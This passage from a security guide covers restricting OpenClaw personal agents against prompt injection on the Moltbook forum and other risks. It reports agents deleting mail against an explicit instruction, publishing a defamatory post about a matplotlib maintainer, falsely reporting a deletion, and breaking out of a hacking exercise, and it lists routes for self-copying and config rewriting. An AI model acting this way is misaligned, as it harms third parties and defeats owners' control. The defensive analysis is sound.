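The owner has made two decisions instead of more than 60, and could judge both without understanding a shell command. The email still needs its own approval after the owner has approved the plan, because the agent may depart from the plan or put something unexpected in the message. An automatic checker, if available, can review the file moves and stop any that fall outside the plan.

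The owner should be suspicious of a plan that contains an action they didn't ask for, even if the agent gives a good reason for it. An agent that has read a stranger's text may include the stranger's request in its plan, and a well-written plan can make that request look routine. If the landlord's last email asked for the deposit to go to a new account, the owner should call the landlord before approving the payment.

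Overnight jobs can use the same design if they prepare irreversible actions without carrying them out. The agent can save emails as drafts, leave files in the bin and list bills that need paying. The owner then reviews everything together in the morning.

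## How much of what agents say on forums they could still do

An agent that can post on a forum can write about anything, even if its owner has removed its other powers. Agents on Moltbook have complained about their owners, announced a religion and told one another to run commands. An agent needs a shell, a mailbox, a payment card or some other power to do more than write, so an owner can work out which of these posts their own agent could act on by checking which powers it has.

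### What researchers have measured on Moltbook

Posts that tell the reader to do something are common. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts for words that might prompt an action and found that 7,173 of them (18.4 percent) contained at least one. Their list included "do", "use", "run" and "should", so "everyone should read more poetry" would count as well as "run this script". The share of posts that urged something risky was probably much lower. Manik and Wang also had no record of what any agent did after reading a post.

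Posts containing these words drew more warnings from other agents than posts without them. Most comments were neutral, though, and agreement was more common than warnings overall.

*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) examined 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 28 to 31 January 2026 and counted 506 injection attacks aimed at AI readers, equal to about 2.6 percent of the number of posts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites examples from this assessment that could push an agent to upvote posts, follow accounts or make API calls. An agent needs only a forum account to upvote posts and follow accounts.

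People directed at least some of these attacks. *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, an article from Simula, the Norwegian laboratory where Riegler and Gautam work, names "TheHackerMan" as one of the most prolific manipulators. Riegler says such agents "were instructed to have this behaviour". Spam and posts about cryptocurrency later became more common.

The most detailed attempt to separate agents' own posts from those steered by people is by Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, who used the timing of posts. Regular gaps between posts suggested that an agent was following its schedule of visits, and erratic gaps suggested that a person was prompting it. Li divided the standard deviation of each author's gaps by the average gap, which gives a low number for regular posting and a high one for erratic posting:

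| Result | Authors | Share | How Li classified them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1,510 | 15.3% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| Above 1.0 | 5,387 | 54.8% | Influenced by a person |

This method probably undercounts autonomous agents. Suppose an agent visits every four hours but posts on only half its visits, at random. Its result would be about 0.71, which Li would classify as unclear, even if no person ever intervened. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. Random skipping alone would not push the expected result above 1.0, but a long outage on the owner's computer could.

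Li also had no posts whose true authorship was known, and had to leave out the 82 percent of authors with fewer than five posts. The main check on the method came from a 44-hour shutdown that began on 31 January, after researchers found that Moltbook had left its database open. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7 percent had irregular timing. Li takes this to confirm that people were operating those agents. But no agent could return until its owner reconnected it, so the result may only show which owners were paying the most attention.

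Li's paper also includes evidence that doesn't depend on timing. The open database showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, and let people post as any agent. Four apparently coordinated accounts wrote about a third of the comments in Li's initial collection.

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness, hostility to humans and Crustafarianism, a religion based on lobsters. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li attributes four to people. The fifth, the habit of writing about "my human", came from Moltbook's skill file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The origin of the sixth, claims about secret languages, remained unclear. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43 percent of posts before the shutdown to 0.06 percent afterwards, which fits Li's view that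 people had been promoting them.

These studies cover only Moltbook's first weeks, and the forum has grown since then. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Competitors have also appeared. ClawBeat reported that The Collectives, which is advertised as a better forum for agents, launched that month. The early figures for injections and human steering may no longer hold for Moltbook and may not apply to other forums.

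### Which powers an agent would need

Forum posts can make agents open links. The security company Zenity published Moltbook posts linking to a website it controlled, and more than 1,000 separate agent installations visited the site within a week, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Zenity did nothing further with them, but the same web requests could have carried stolen text in their addresses. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents read the posts. A forum agent whose network allowlist contained only the forum and its model provider could not have opened the link.

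The table applies the same reasoning to seven things agents talk about:

| What the agent talks about | Power it would need | Restriction that removes the power | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaining about its owner | A forum account | None, unless the owner approves each post or closes the account | The public complaint |
| Revealing its owner's details | Mail, files, memory or past sessions | A separate forum agent with no private data | Anything the owner has told the forum agent |
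| Urging others to run a command | A forum account to urge it, and a shell to run it | Denying the shell, which only stops the agent from running the command itself | Other agents and people may run it |
| Moving to a private channel | Mail, a chat account or open web access | An allowlist with only the forum and the model provider | The forum's direct messages, and codes in public posts |
| Spending money | A stored card, a logged-in shop or a cryptocurrency wallet | Removing payment credentials | Charges for using the model, up to the owner's spending limit |
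| Copying itself | Its files and keys, a way to send them and a computer to run them on | Denying the shell and file tools, limiting the network and keeping keys outside the container | Posting its instructions for someone else to use |
| Changing its own settings | File tools, a shell or OpenClaw's configuration tools | Denying those tools and making its instruction files read-only | A change of behaviour that lasts for the session |

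Most personal agents can't fully copy themselves, because the model runs on a provider's computers. They could still copy their instructions, memory and keys to a rented server and continue from there with the same provider. If the model runs on the owner's computer, the owner should also keep the model's files outside the agent's container.

Crustafarianism shows how an agent could change its own settings after reading a post. To become a "prophet", an agent reportedly had to run a shell script that rewrote its configuration and the file describing its personality. Without a shell or file tools, an agent could announce its conversion but couldn't run the script. The Moltbook skill can still load new instructions at each visit, so the owner should check a saved copy and have the agent use that instead of the live version.

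For the home agent, the restrictions make the most difference to private data, commands and money:

| What the agent talks about | Original home agent with seven powers | Separate forum agent after restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Complaining about its owner | Can post the complaint and email it to the owner's contacts | Can post it |
| Revealing its owner's details | Can publish mail, tax returns and old transcripts | Has no private details to publish |
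| Urging others to run a command | Can urge it, and run it under the owner's user account | Can urge it |
| Moving to a private channel | Can use mail or open an account elsewhere | Can use the forum's direct messages |
| Spending money | Can buy things from any shop where the owner is logged in | Can use up its model budget |
| Copying itself | Can send its files and keys to another computer | Can post its own instructions |
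| Changing its own settings | Can rewrite its memory and create scheduled jobs | Can't make lasting changes |

The owner still has an acting agent with a mail tool and a shell, so the restricted column is accurate only if forum posts never reach that agent, whether directly, through shared memory, or in a message from the forum agent.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project required a person to take part in any new contribution and understand the change. According to Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent then looked up his past contributions and personal information and published a blog post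 accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". The post, he writes, presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) notes that the agent also replied to the closed proposal with a link to the post.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which preserves part of a later post by Shambaugh, quotes the operator as saying that the agent ran OpenClaw in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had told it to look for bugs in scientific software, propose fixes and blog about its work. They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They left it running for six days after the attack appeared. This account is hard to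 check because the operator's identity is unknown.

The sandbox and separate accounts protected the operator's data but did not protect Shambaugh. The agent also appears to have satisfied both rules for combining powers. It read strangers' text and could publish, but it lacked the third element of Willison's trifecta, access to the operator's private data. Meta's Rule of Two also allows such an agent to work unsupervised, unless its GitHub account counts as a sensitive system. Both rules mainly protect an agent's owner rather than third parties such as Shambaugh.

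A network allowlist would probably have failed too, because the blog was on GitHub's own hosting service and the agent needed GitHub for its work. Removing the agent's permission to publish the blog would have stopped the blog post, but the agent could still have made the same accusations in a comment on the matplotlib project.

Requiring the operator to confirm each public post or comment would have had the best chance of preventing the attack, because the operator would have seen the full text before anyone else did. But an operator who tells an agent not to ask may well approve the post without reading it. An agent that does this sort of work would be safer if it proposed code and saved its replies as drafts.

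The operator had also connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that some of its instructions had changed there. They couldn't say when lines such as "Don't stand down" were added to its personality file, so the forum's role in the attack is uncertain. A read-only file would have ruled out this explanation and kept the agent from making itself more combative.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Later that month Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was sorting her mail. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

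According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit within the amount of text the model can take in. The larger inbox probably filled that space much faster than the test inbox had. The database describes an attempt to delete the emails, but TechBriefly reports that the agent did delete them.

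None of the reports mentions an attacker, so separating a reader agent from an acting agent wouldn't necessarily have helped. An acting agent with permission to delete could have made the same mistake. A network allowlist would have let the deletions through because the mail service was a permitted destination. Running the agent on a separate computer didn't prevent the deletions either.

A read-only mail credential would have prevented the deletions. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent didn't need permission to change anything. A confirmation gate in the mail tool would also have worked if Yue had read the prompts, because the tool would still have required approval after the model lost the instruction. If Yue had wanted the agent to do the deleting, a tool that could only move messages to a recoverable folder would have limited the damage.

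Yue's difficulty in stopping the agent is a good reason to give it a separate credential. An owner who can revoke that credential from a phone, through the mail provider's website, doesn't need the agent to obey a command to stop.

### The Agents of Chaos experiment

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when many people can talk to lightly restricted agents. They ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, Discord and unrestricted shells, and could edit their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

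The isolation kept the agents away from the researchers' personal computers, but they could still do harm with the accounts and files they had been given:

| What an agent did | What would probably have stopped it | What would not have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Wiped its own mail setup after a stranger asked it to keep a secret and delete an email | Denying the shell, or accepting instructions only from its owner | The isolated virtual machine |
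| Gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and the text of nine others' messages | An allowlist of people who could give it instructions | A network allowlist that permitted Discord |
| Deleted its memory and instructions for someone using its owner's display name | Checking the permanent account ID, or read-only files | Checking only the display name |
| Removed people from a Discord server because an outsider's document listed them as banned | Removing its power to manage members | Keeping it off the owner's computer |
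| Emailed a false accusation about a named person to all its contacts | An allowlist of recipients, or approval before sending | Protecting the owner's private data |

In the mail setup, too, an agent's words differed from its actions. The agent, Ash, reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still on the mail provider's server. When its owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it, Ash wrote on Moltbook that "Nuclear options work". Another agent then put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing a password. Anyone who read only the forum would have badly misunderstood what had happened.

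The restrictions would only partly have contained the false accusation. A researcher posing as Ash's owner claimed that a named person was planning violence and told Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its contacts and tried to post on Moltbook, but a temporary suspension unrelated to the test blocked the post. An allowlist of mail recipients would have stopped the emails to outsiders, but Ash could still have published the accusation on the forum once the suspension ended.

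The agents also refused several harmful requests. One wouldn't publish a fake system notice on Moltbook with hidden instructions telling other agents to send out their identifiers. Another refused to forge the sender's address on an email, and a third wouldn't alter stored emails, though it had the access to do so. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that particular failures were possible, not to measure how often they occur. Their results can be used to check whether a restriction covers a known failure, but not to estimate how likely an ordinary owner's agent is to fail.

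### What stays open after restriction

An agent with only a forum account can still insult people, spread rumours and publish spam. Koebler (2026) writes in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* that agents now have enough power and permission to be "extremely annoying online". It is hard to tell how often this becomes harassment. In November 2026, Matias (2026) was still asking on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples.

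An owner can reduce this risk by limiting how often the agent posts, reading its posts regularly and requiring approval before it names a real person. A program that checks posts might miss someone who is unnamed but still identifiable. If the owner doesn't need the agent to post, giving it read-only access to the forum removes the problem.

An agent without a shell can still persuade someone else to run a command. Fortune describes 14 fake skills that appeared on ClawHub within days, posing as cryptocurrency trading tools. One reached the site's front page and tricked users into pasting a command that downloaded harmful software. A restricted forum agent could recommend such a skill in good faith after reading about it in another post.

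Agents don't seem to influence one another deeply through ordinary conversation. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that taking part in Moltbook changed agents' writing only modestly, and that no agent stayed a leading influence for long. But *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted towards the kinds of content that attracted upvotes. An attacker doesn't need lasting influence, as Zenity needed each agent to follow only one link.

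An agent can do harm using only the powers it is permitted, for example by voting for a scam. In *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, Spinner and Illingworth describe a post whose writer predicted that it would reach the top of the forum and apologised for tricking agents into upvoting it. The post received 26,729 upvotes. Some may have come from automated accounts, and a joke post does little harm, but the same method could promote a worthless cryptocurrency to people who trust the rankings.

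Agents can also waste money without a payment card. Shapira and colleagues told two agents to reply to each other's messages and ask follow-up questions. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That would cost little with most models, but many such conversations could be expensive. A spending limit stops the charges, though the agent may then be unavailable when its owner needs it.

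Memory can carry the influence of a forum post into an agent's private work. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that Palo Alto Networks considers persistent memory a fourth danger alongside the trifecta. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* explains how a forum post could get an agent to add an item to its old HEARTBEAT.md checklist and then follow it as its owner's instruction. An agent that can edit its scheduled jobs or memory has the same weakness.

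Giving the forum agent its own workspace and Gateway closes the automatic routes between it and the acting agent, but the owner can still copy text across by hand. If the forum agent recommends a way to organise mail and the owner pastes the recommendation into a chat with the acting agent, that agent receives a stranger's instructions as a message from its owner. It is safer for the owner to describe the idea in their own words and leave out any commands or links.

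Withholding information about the owner from the forum agent also makes it much harder for the agent to introduce its owner to other people. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent that discussed its Indonesian owner's work in public, met another Indonesian's agent and introduced the two owners. An owner who wants such introductions can write the agent a short public profile containing only what they would put on their own website.

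### An illustration with 10,000 agents

Restrictions on some agents also reduce the total harm that a malicious post can cause. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for Moltbook. Suppose 10,000 agents read an instruction to publish their owners' mail, and 2.83 percent would follow it, the share of attacks that succeeded against Cheng and Tsao's single agent. If 90 percent of the agents have no access to mail, the result is:

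| | Agents |
|---|---|
| Read the instruction | 10,000 |
| Would follow it | 283 |
| Would follow it and have access to mail | About 28 |

The 90 percent figure is invented, and the actual share depends on how many owners restrict their agents. The calculation also assumes that restricted and unrestricted agents are equally easy to fool, but owners who don't restrict their agents may choose weaker models or install more unchecked skills. If 30 percent of the 283 agents had access to mail, for example, about 85 would publish it.

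An attacker can also write more than one post. If each of ten different posts had an independent 2.83 percent chance of fooling any given agent, about 2,500 of the 10,000 agents would follow at least one. If 90 percent of all the agents still lacked access to mail, about 250 of those 2,500 would have it. The 9,000 agents without access couldn't publish their owners' mail no matter how many posts they read.

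### Whether the talk shows what agents would do

The restrictions limit what a post can lead to, whether the idea comes from an attacker or from the agent itself. They don't show whether an agent that writes about escaping its owner's control would try to escape if it could, and people disagree about how much such posts reveal.

One view is that the posts reveal very little about the agents. A language model writes text that suits its setting, and posts about consciousness and rebellion suit a forum for AI agents. Astral Codex Ten describes "it's all play and confabulation" as the smart bet, though it treats some of the posts as remarkable. Li's findings support this view, since people and Moltbook's instructions seem to have started most of the themes that alarmed the public. Shapira and colleagues also found that their agents rarely pursued goals on their own initiative and usually asked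 people for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Faulty scheduling may explain part of this, but the researchers saw no increase in initiative after fixing it.

The opposing view is that the talk deserves attention even if much of it is role-play. A model that is playing a rebellious machine and has a shell may run a command as the next step in the role. Human steering isn't entirely reassuring either, because a model that accepts a hostile role from a person may also act on it. For harms such as defamation, writing the post is itself the harmful act. MJ Rathbun's operator says nobody asked for the attack on Shambaugh, yet the agent researched him, wrote the post and published it.

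Agents have also used a message board while doing real damage. According to a Register column excerpted by LampLighter (2026) in *OpEd*, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking exercise in July 2026 and seized some assets of the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI later described the message board involved. Those agents had been given a hacking task, so the incident is weak evidence about agents that only chat on Moltbook.

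The Moltbook studies can't settle the disagreement because they rely mainly on public posts and don't follow what the same agents did with their tools. Researchers could test this better by giving agents fake mailboxes, money and credentials in an isolated environment, then checking whether those that had written about misusing such things were more likely to try. They would also have to record what people had told each agent to do. If the agents that talked most about escaping were no more likely to attempt it, their posts would be poor evidence of danger.

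A restricted agent's good behaviour is poor evidence of how it would behave with more powers. A forum agent that has never had a shell, for example, hasn't shown that it would use one safely. Before giving an agent more powers, an owner should test it with dummy accounts rather than rely on its clean record or friendly posts.

Blocked network requests are more informative. If a forum agent writes that it wants to move to a private server, the owner can check the network log for attempts to reach one. An attempt doesn't prove the agent formed the plan itself, because it may have followed another agent's link. Either way, the owner should keep the destination blocked and find out which post or instruction led to the request.

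## Why hobbyists leave the restrictions off

Many owners evidently don't apply the restrictions. There seems to be no survey of how many turn on the sandbox or remove the shell, so their reasons must be inferred from other evidence.

The closest thing to a study of owners is *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, by Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026). They collected Reddit posts about OpenClaw from 31 January to 26 April 2026 and used a language model to sort 73,093 first-person accounts by what the writer cared about and how things had turned out. The study counts posts rather than people, covers only owners who write on Reddit, and ends four months before version 2.0.

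### Whether owners know the advice

The simplest explanation is ignorance. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, tested something close to it. The three researchers, at York University in Canada, searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and found 162 that raised a concrete security concern about OpenClaw. They then extracted 543 suggestions from the comments on those posts:

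| What commenters recommended | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Least privilege and access control | 27% |
| Isolation, for example in a container | 17% |
| Monitoring and logging | 14% |
| Checking skills and plugins | 12% |
| Protecting credentials | 10% |
| Human approval | 10% |
| Limiting network exposure | 10% |

People clearly share security advice, most often least privilege, but the study doesn't show whether they follow it. People who comment on security posts probably also know more than the average owner. Only about one post in 150 raised a security concern, so an owner who wasn't looking for advice could easily miss it.

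Some of the advice is less safe than it sounds. One commenter recommended giving the agent a GitHub token that only allows it to create pull requests, a permission GitHub doesn't offer. Another has the agent ask for confirmation before it makes changes. If that is only a written instruction, the agent can lose it, as Summer Yue's agent did.

Ignorance of the risks explains only some unrestricted agents, because owners who know the advice don't always follow it. *How to Harden OpenClaw Security*, by Fernando Lucktemberg, gives detailed instructions for restricting an installation. The newsletter writer who published the guide was running three OpenClaw agents every day and admitted to being still partway through applying it.

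### OpenClaw's defence of its defaults

By default, an OpenClaw agent runs commands on the host without asking. OpenClaw calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", and advises owners to add approvals or an allowlist only if their situation calls for them.

The defence rests on the assumption that each Gateway serves one trusted person. If only the owner can give the agent instructions, an approval prompt mostly asks them to confirm something they have just requested. One owner quoted by Ma, Yang and colleagues complained that their Mac mini kept asking permission to do things they had told it to do, and concluded that they must have set it up wrongly.

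This is a reasonable defence for an agent that reads only its owner's messages, although such an agent can still misunderstand a request. The defence is much weaker for an agent that reads strangers' mail or web pages, yet the default for running commands is the same in both cases.

Version 2.0 made some things safer. Pogorelec reports that setup now stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without a login. Owners can also give each session read-only, guarded, workspace or full access. But the sandbox is still off by default, according to the technology site TechSpot, and OpenClaw says that an existing session with no permission mode keeps its earlier settings after the upgrade.

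Defaults probably explain a large share of unrestricted agents, because keeping them takes no effort or decision. They can't explain why some owners go further than the defaults. In a sample of posts about what agents could do by themselves, Ma, Yang and colleagues found owners who kept adding powers, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for their agent. A safer default would slow such an owner down, though probably only briefly.

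### What counts of exposed installations show

Security companies scan the internet for OpenClaw Gateways that anyone can reach. News reports often treat the results as a measure of careless owners, but the counts differ widely:

| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Who reported the count |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys, from its own scan |
| February, first 24 hours of scanning | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, from its own scan |
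| February, peak | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, using Censys data |
| Late March | More than 500,000 | *ASTELD*, citing other reports |

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* explains that OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default. Most of the installations Censys found still required a token, so an installation that can be reached from the internet can't necessarily be used by anyone who finds it. One owner in Ma, Yang and colleagues' study believed that OpenClaw accepts connections from any network by default. The ready-made container images do accept outside connections, which may explain part of the confusion.

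Estimates of the share of exposed installations that an attacker could take over also differ. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4 percent, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 63 percent from the same company's research. The figures may come from different days or cover different flaws. The highest count of exposed installations, in *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, is second-hand and about eight times the Censys figure for the same period.

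CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) calculates that exposure fell by about 53 percent between the February peak and the end of March, and attributes the drop partly to public warnings. If that is right, many owners will act on a specific warning that has a simple fix. But the February and March counts come from different companies, and some owners may have just stopped using OpenClaw.

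About half of the remaining installations were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies. CyberDesserts suggests that security advice had reached fewer of those owners because there was less coverage in Chinese. But official Chinese guidance for OpenClaw users existed by then. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists a version of that guidance from 23 March, eight days before the scan.

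Even a perfect count would be weak evidence about least privilege, because a scan shows whether strangers can reach the Gateway but not what the agent can do. The home agent has access to a shell and its owner's mail, but it sits behind a home router and wouldn't appear in any of these figures. As CyberDesserts points out, an owner who closes the exposed port drops out of the count without removing any of the agent's permissions.

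### Lost usefulness and effort

Owners who have thought about the restrictions often say that a restricted agent isn't worth having. Ramon Chavez, who uses OpenClaw at home every day, writes that every permission check makes the agent less useful. In his experience, sandboxed agents constantly break because they can't download software or work across folders, and people approve prompts by reflex. He still recommends layers of restrictions, but says the choice now is between full access and a sandbox that makes the agent useless.

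The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told 404 Media that there will always be a trade-off between capability and risk. He also warned against giving an agent access to everything just because it is convenient.

Measurements support Chavez on some restrictions but not others. In Hu and colleagues' test, CaMeL halved the number of tasks an agent completed, while their own Twin Agent barely reduced it overall. Both are research designs that few hobbyists would install. Nobody seems to have measured how many everyday tasks fail when an owner turns on OpenClaw's sandbox or copies its hardened configuration, which is the loss that matters to most owners.

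Some restrictions should barely make an agent less useful. For example, an owner who never asks the agent to change its own configuration loses nothing by denying it the tools to do so. Lost usefulness is therefore a good explanation for why hobbyists leave the shell and the mailbox connected, but not for why they leave every setting unchanged.

Effort may explain the rest. Lucktemberg estimates the time for three levels of protection, each of which builds on the one before:

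| Level | Setup | Monthly upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: separate server, firewall, separate accounts | 3–4 hours | None given |
| Standard: tool allowlists, narrower permissions, monitoring | 2 more hours | 30–45 minutes |
| Advanced: containers, network filtering, separate agents | 2–3 more hours | 60 minutes |

The standard level, which Lucktemberg recommends for most hobbyists, takes an estimated 11 to 15 hours over the first year. The estimate assumes that the owner is comfortable with Linux, and Lucktemberg tells beginners to double it. Many owners are already tired of setup by the time OpenClaw works. One owner in Ma, Yang and colleagues' study who had finished the installation called it "annoying as hell to setup".

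Lucktemberg offers a script that applies all three levels in 10 to 15 minutes, compared with seven to nine hours by hand. Such scripts don't fully solve the problem, because effort isn't the only obstacle.

But the guide also lists accounts that an owner should never connect, however well they have secured the agent. These include their main email account, work accounts, bank, password manager and main GitHub account. For many people, access to these accounts is the reason to have a personal agent, and no script can make up for leaving them out.

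Some owners accept limits and seem content with them. Ma, Yang and colleagues quote one who ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from their files, and another who let the agent do outreach work with one rule, that nothing is sent without a human. The writer's concern was satisfied in 76 percent of the posts that were about access and also described how well the agent had done its work. This doesn't prove that limits are harmless, because owners whose restricted agents failed may have removed the limits or stopped posting.

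### How programmers treat permission checks

The best data on user behaviour come from Claude Code, which, unlike OpenClaw, had long asked for approval by default. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25 percent of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. It also found that 62 percent of users had bypassed the checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

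Users also weaken the checks through their settings. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were broad. Many permitted a program such as Python, which can run any code it is given, so Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to permitting everything.

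The 62 percent figure is easy to over-read because it combines people who switched off every check with people who once got tired of approving the same harmless command. The 25 percent figure is more worrying, but it is a share of sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may also have run in containers, where skipping the prompts is far less dangerous.

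These users are only a rough stand-in for OpenClaw owners:

- They are mostly programmers, who can judge a shell command better than most hobbyists and can usually restore changed files from a project's history.
- A coding session can produce dozens of prompts, whereas an agent that sorts mail may need only a few a day.
- Claude Code users had to choose to bypass the checks, while OpenClaw owners have to choose to add them.
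- Some work for companies that set rules for them.

The difference in defaults suggests that more than 25 percent of OpenClaw agents run without approvals. The difference in the number of prompts suggests that hobbyists might tolerate approvals better if they had them. Checking either inference would require data from OpenClaw owners.

The Claude Code data weaken the idea that people skip restrictions only because they don't know about them. These users saw a prompt each time, so they knew what they were switching off. Many probably judged, correctly, that most of the prompts were for harmless commands. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers suggests that they also gave up little protection, since people who kept the prompts approved most of the dangerous commands anyway.

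### When nothing has gone wrong

An owner who runs an unrestricted agent for six months without trouble may reasonably feel that the warnings were exaggerated. Johann Rehberger calls this the "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. On earlier space shuttle flights, engineers found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Because the shuttles came back safely, NASA gradually came to accept the damage. Then a seal failed on a cold morning and seven people died. Rehberger argues that companies are making the same mistake with AI by treating the absence of a successful attack as proof that their systems are secure.

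One owner's experience is a poor guide to the risk. Suppose an unrestricted agent has a 0.5 percent chance of a serious incident each week, a figure invented for the example. An owner would have a 77 percent chance of getting through the first year without one. Most owners would report that nothing had happened, even though 23,000 out of every 100,000 had suffered serious harm. Experience is an even poorer guide to data theft, because an owner may never find out about it.

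Owners pay to run an agent every month, but most have never been harmed by an attack. The posts that Ma, Yang and colleagues studied are consistent with this. Owners who wrote about risk mostly described access they had granted rather than harm they had suffered. Among the posts that described an outcome, 6,955 were mainly about money and other resources, and only 1,026 were about risk.

Rehberger's account fits the Claude Code users better than it fits most hobbyists. Claude Code started with a strict rule, which its users have been relaxing. Many OpenClaw owners never had such a rule, because the software was permissive when they installed it. For them, a few months without incident may be a reason not to start restricting the agent.

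Even people who understand the danger find the freedom hard to give up. In his October 2025 talk *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison said he got enormous value from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible but was deeply concerned about the risks. A month earlier he had told The Economist that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", and worried that people might not take prompt injection seriously until that happened. He later predicted a Challenger-style disaster for coding agents in 2026, though in August he said he would love to be proved wrong.

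Smaller incidents haven't been rare. In one report that Akhond and colleagues collected, an agent sent messages on Discord and Instagram without its owner's permission. In another, an agent got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Neither report mentions an attacker. Owners who discount prompt injection because it has never happened to them still have good reason to limit the damage their agents can do by mistake.

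### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy suits a different kind of owner:

| Remedy | Owners it could help | Evidence that it changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Safer defaults | Those who never open the settings | Indirect, from Claude Code |
| Ready-made profiles | Those who are willing but short of time or skill | None on how many owners use them |
| Automatic checkers | Those who are tired of prompts | Some, from coding users |
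| Official guidance | Those who go looking for advice | None |

Akhond and colleagues argue that the repeated advice on Reddit shows users making up for weak built-in safeguards, and that developers should build the controls in. The Claude Code figures give this some support. Three-quarters of sessions started without the checks bypassed, even though the prompts were frequent and often pointless. Users would probably keep a default on longer if it rarely interrupted them.

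OpenClaw's best option is to turn on the sandbox for any session that starts from an email, a web page or a scheduled job. Owners aren't waiting for an answer in most of those sessions, so an occasional failure would annoy them less. But the default sandbox image lacks software that many skills need. Unless OpenClaw fixes that first, owners will learn to switch the sandbox off and may not switch it on again.

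OpenClaw has advertised its ready-made hardened configuration as a "baseline in 60 seconds", and Lucktemberg's script goes much further. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) pairs a guide with a skill that owners can install. Such a skill can help owners find the right settings, but OpenClaw or the operating system must enforce them. Owners also have to trust whoever wrote the profile, because a setup script runs with wide permissions on the machine it is meant to protect.

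The main problem with ready-made profiles is that they remove too much at once. An owner who tries OpenClaw's profiles will probably find that the agent can no longer do what they installed it for, and go back to the defaults. Profiles built around a job, such as sorting mail or managing a calendar, would be easier to keep because each could permit the few tools the job needs and deny the rest.

An automatic checker removes the interruptions that lead people to switch off approvals. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted Claude Code's auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic has also stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens the checker uses, removing another reason to avoid it. While auto mode is on, it ignores rules broad enough to permit any code, so broad rules a user set earlier don't bypass the checker.

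An automated reviewer is the only remedy that makes an agent both safer and more convenient than manual approval, so it is the one owners are most likely to leave on. However, it misses some dangerous actions, especially after a vague request. Owners might also feel free to connect more accounts because of it, which would put more at risk whenever it fails. OpenClaw's reviewer is optional, and there are no published figures on how many owners use it.

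IMDA published its guide in May 2026, drawing on the experience of government agencies and companies including Microsoft, Tencent and the ride-hailing firm Grab. IMDA calls OpenClaw's configuration permissive by default and accepts that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful. The guide's most useful point for hobbyists is that owners should accept the risk intentionally, not because they overlooked the defaults.

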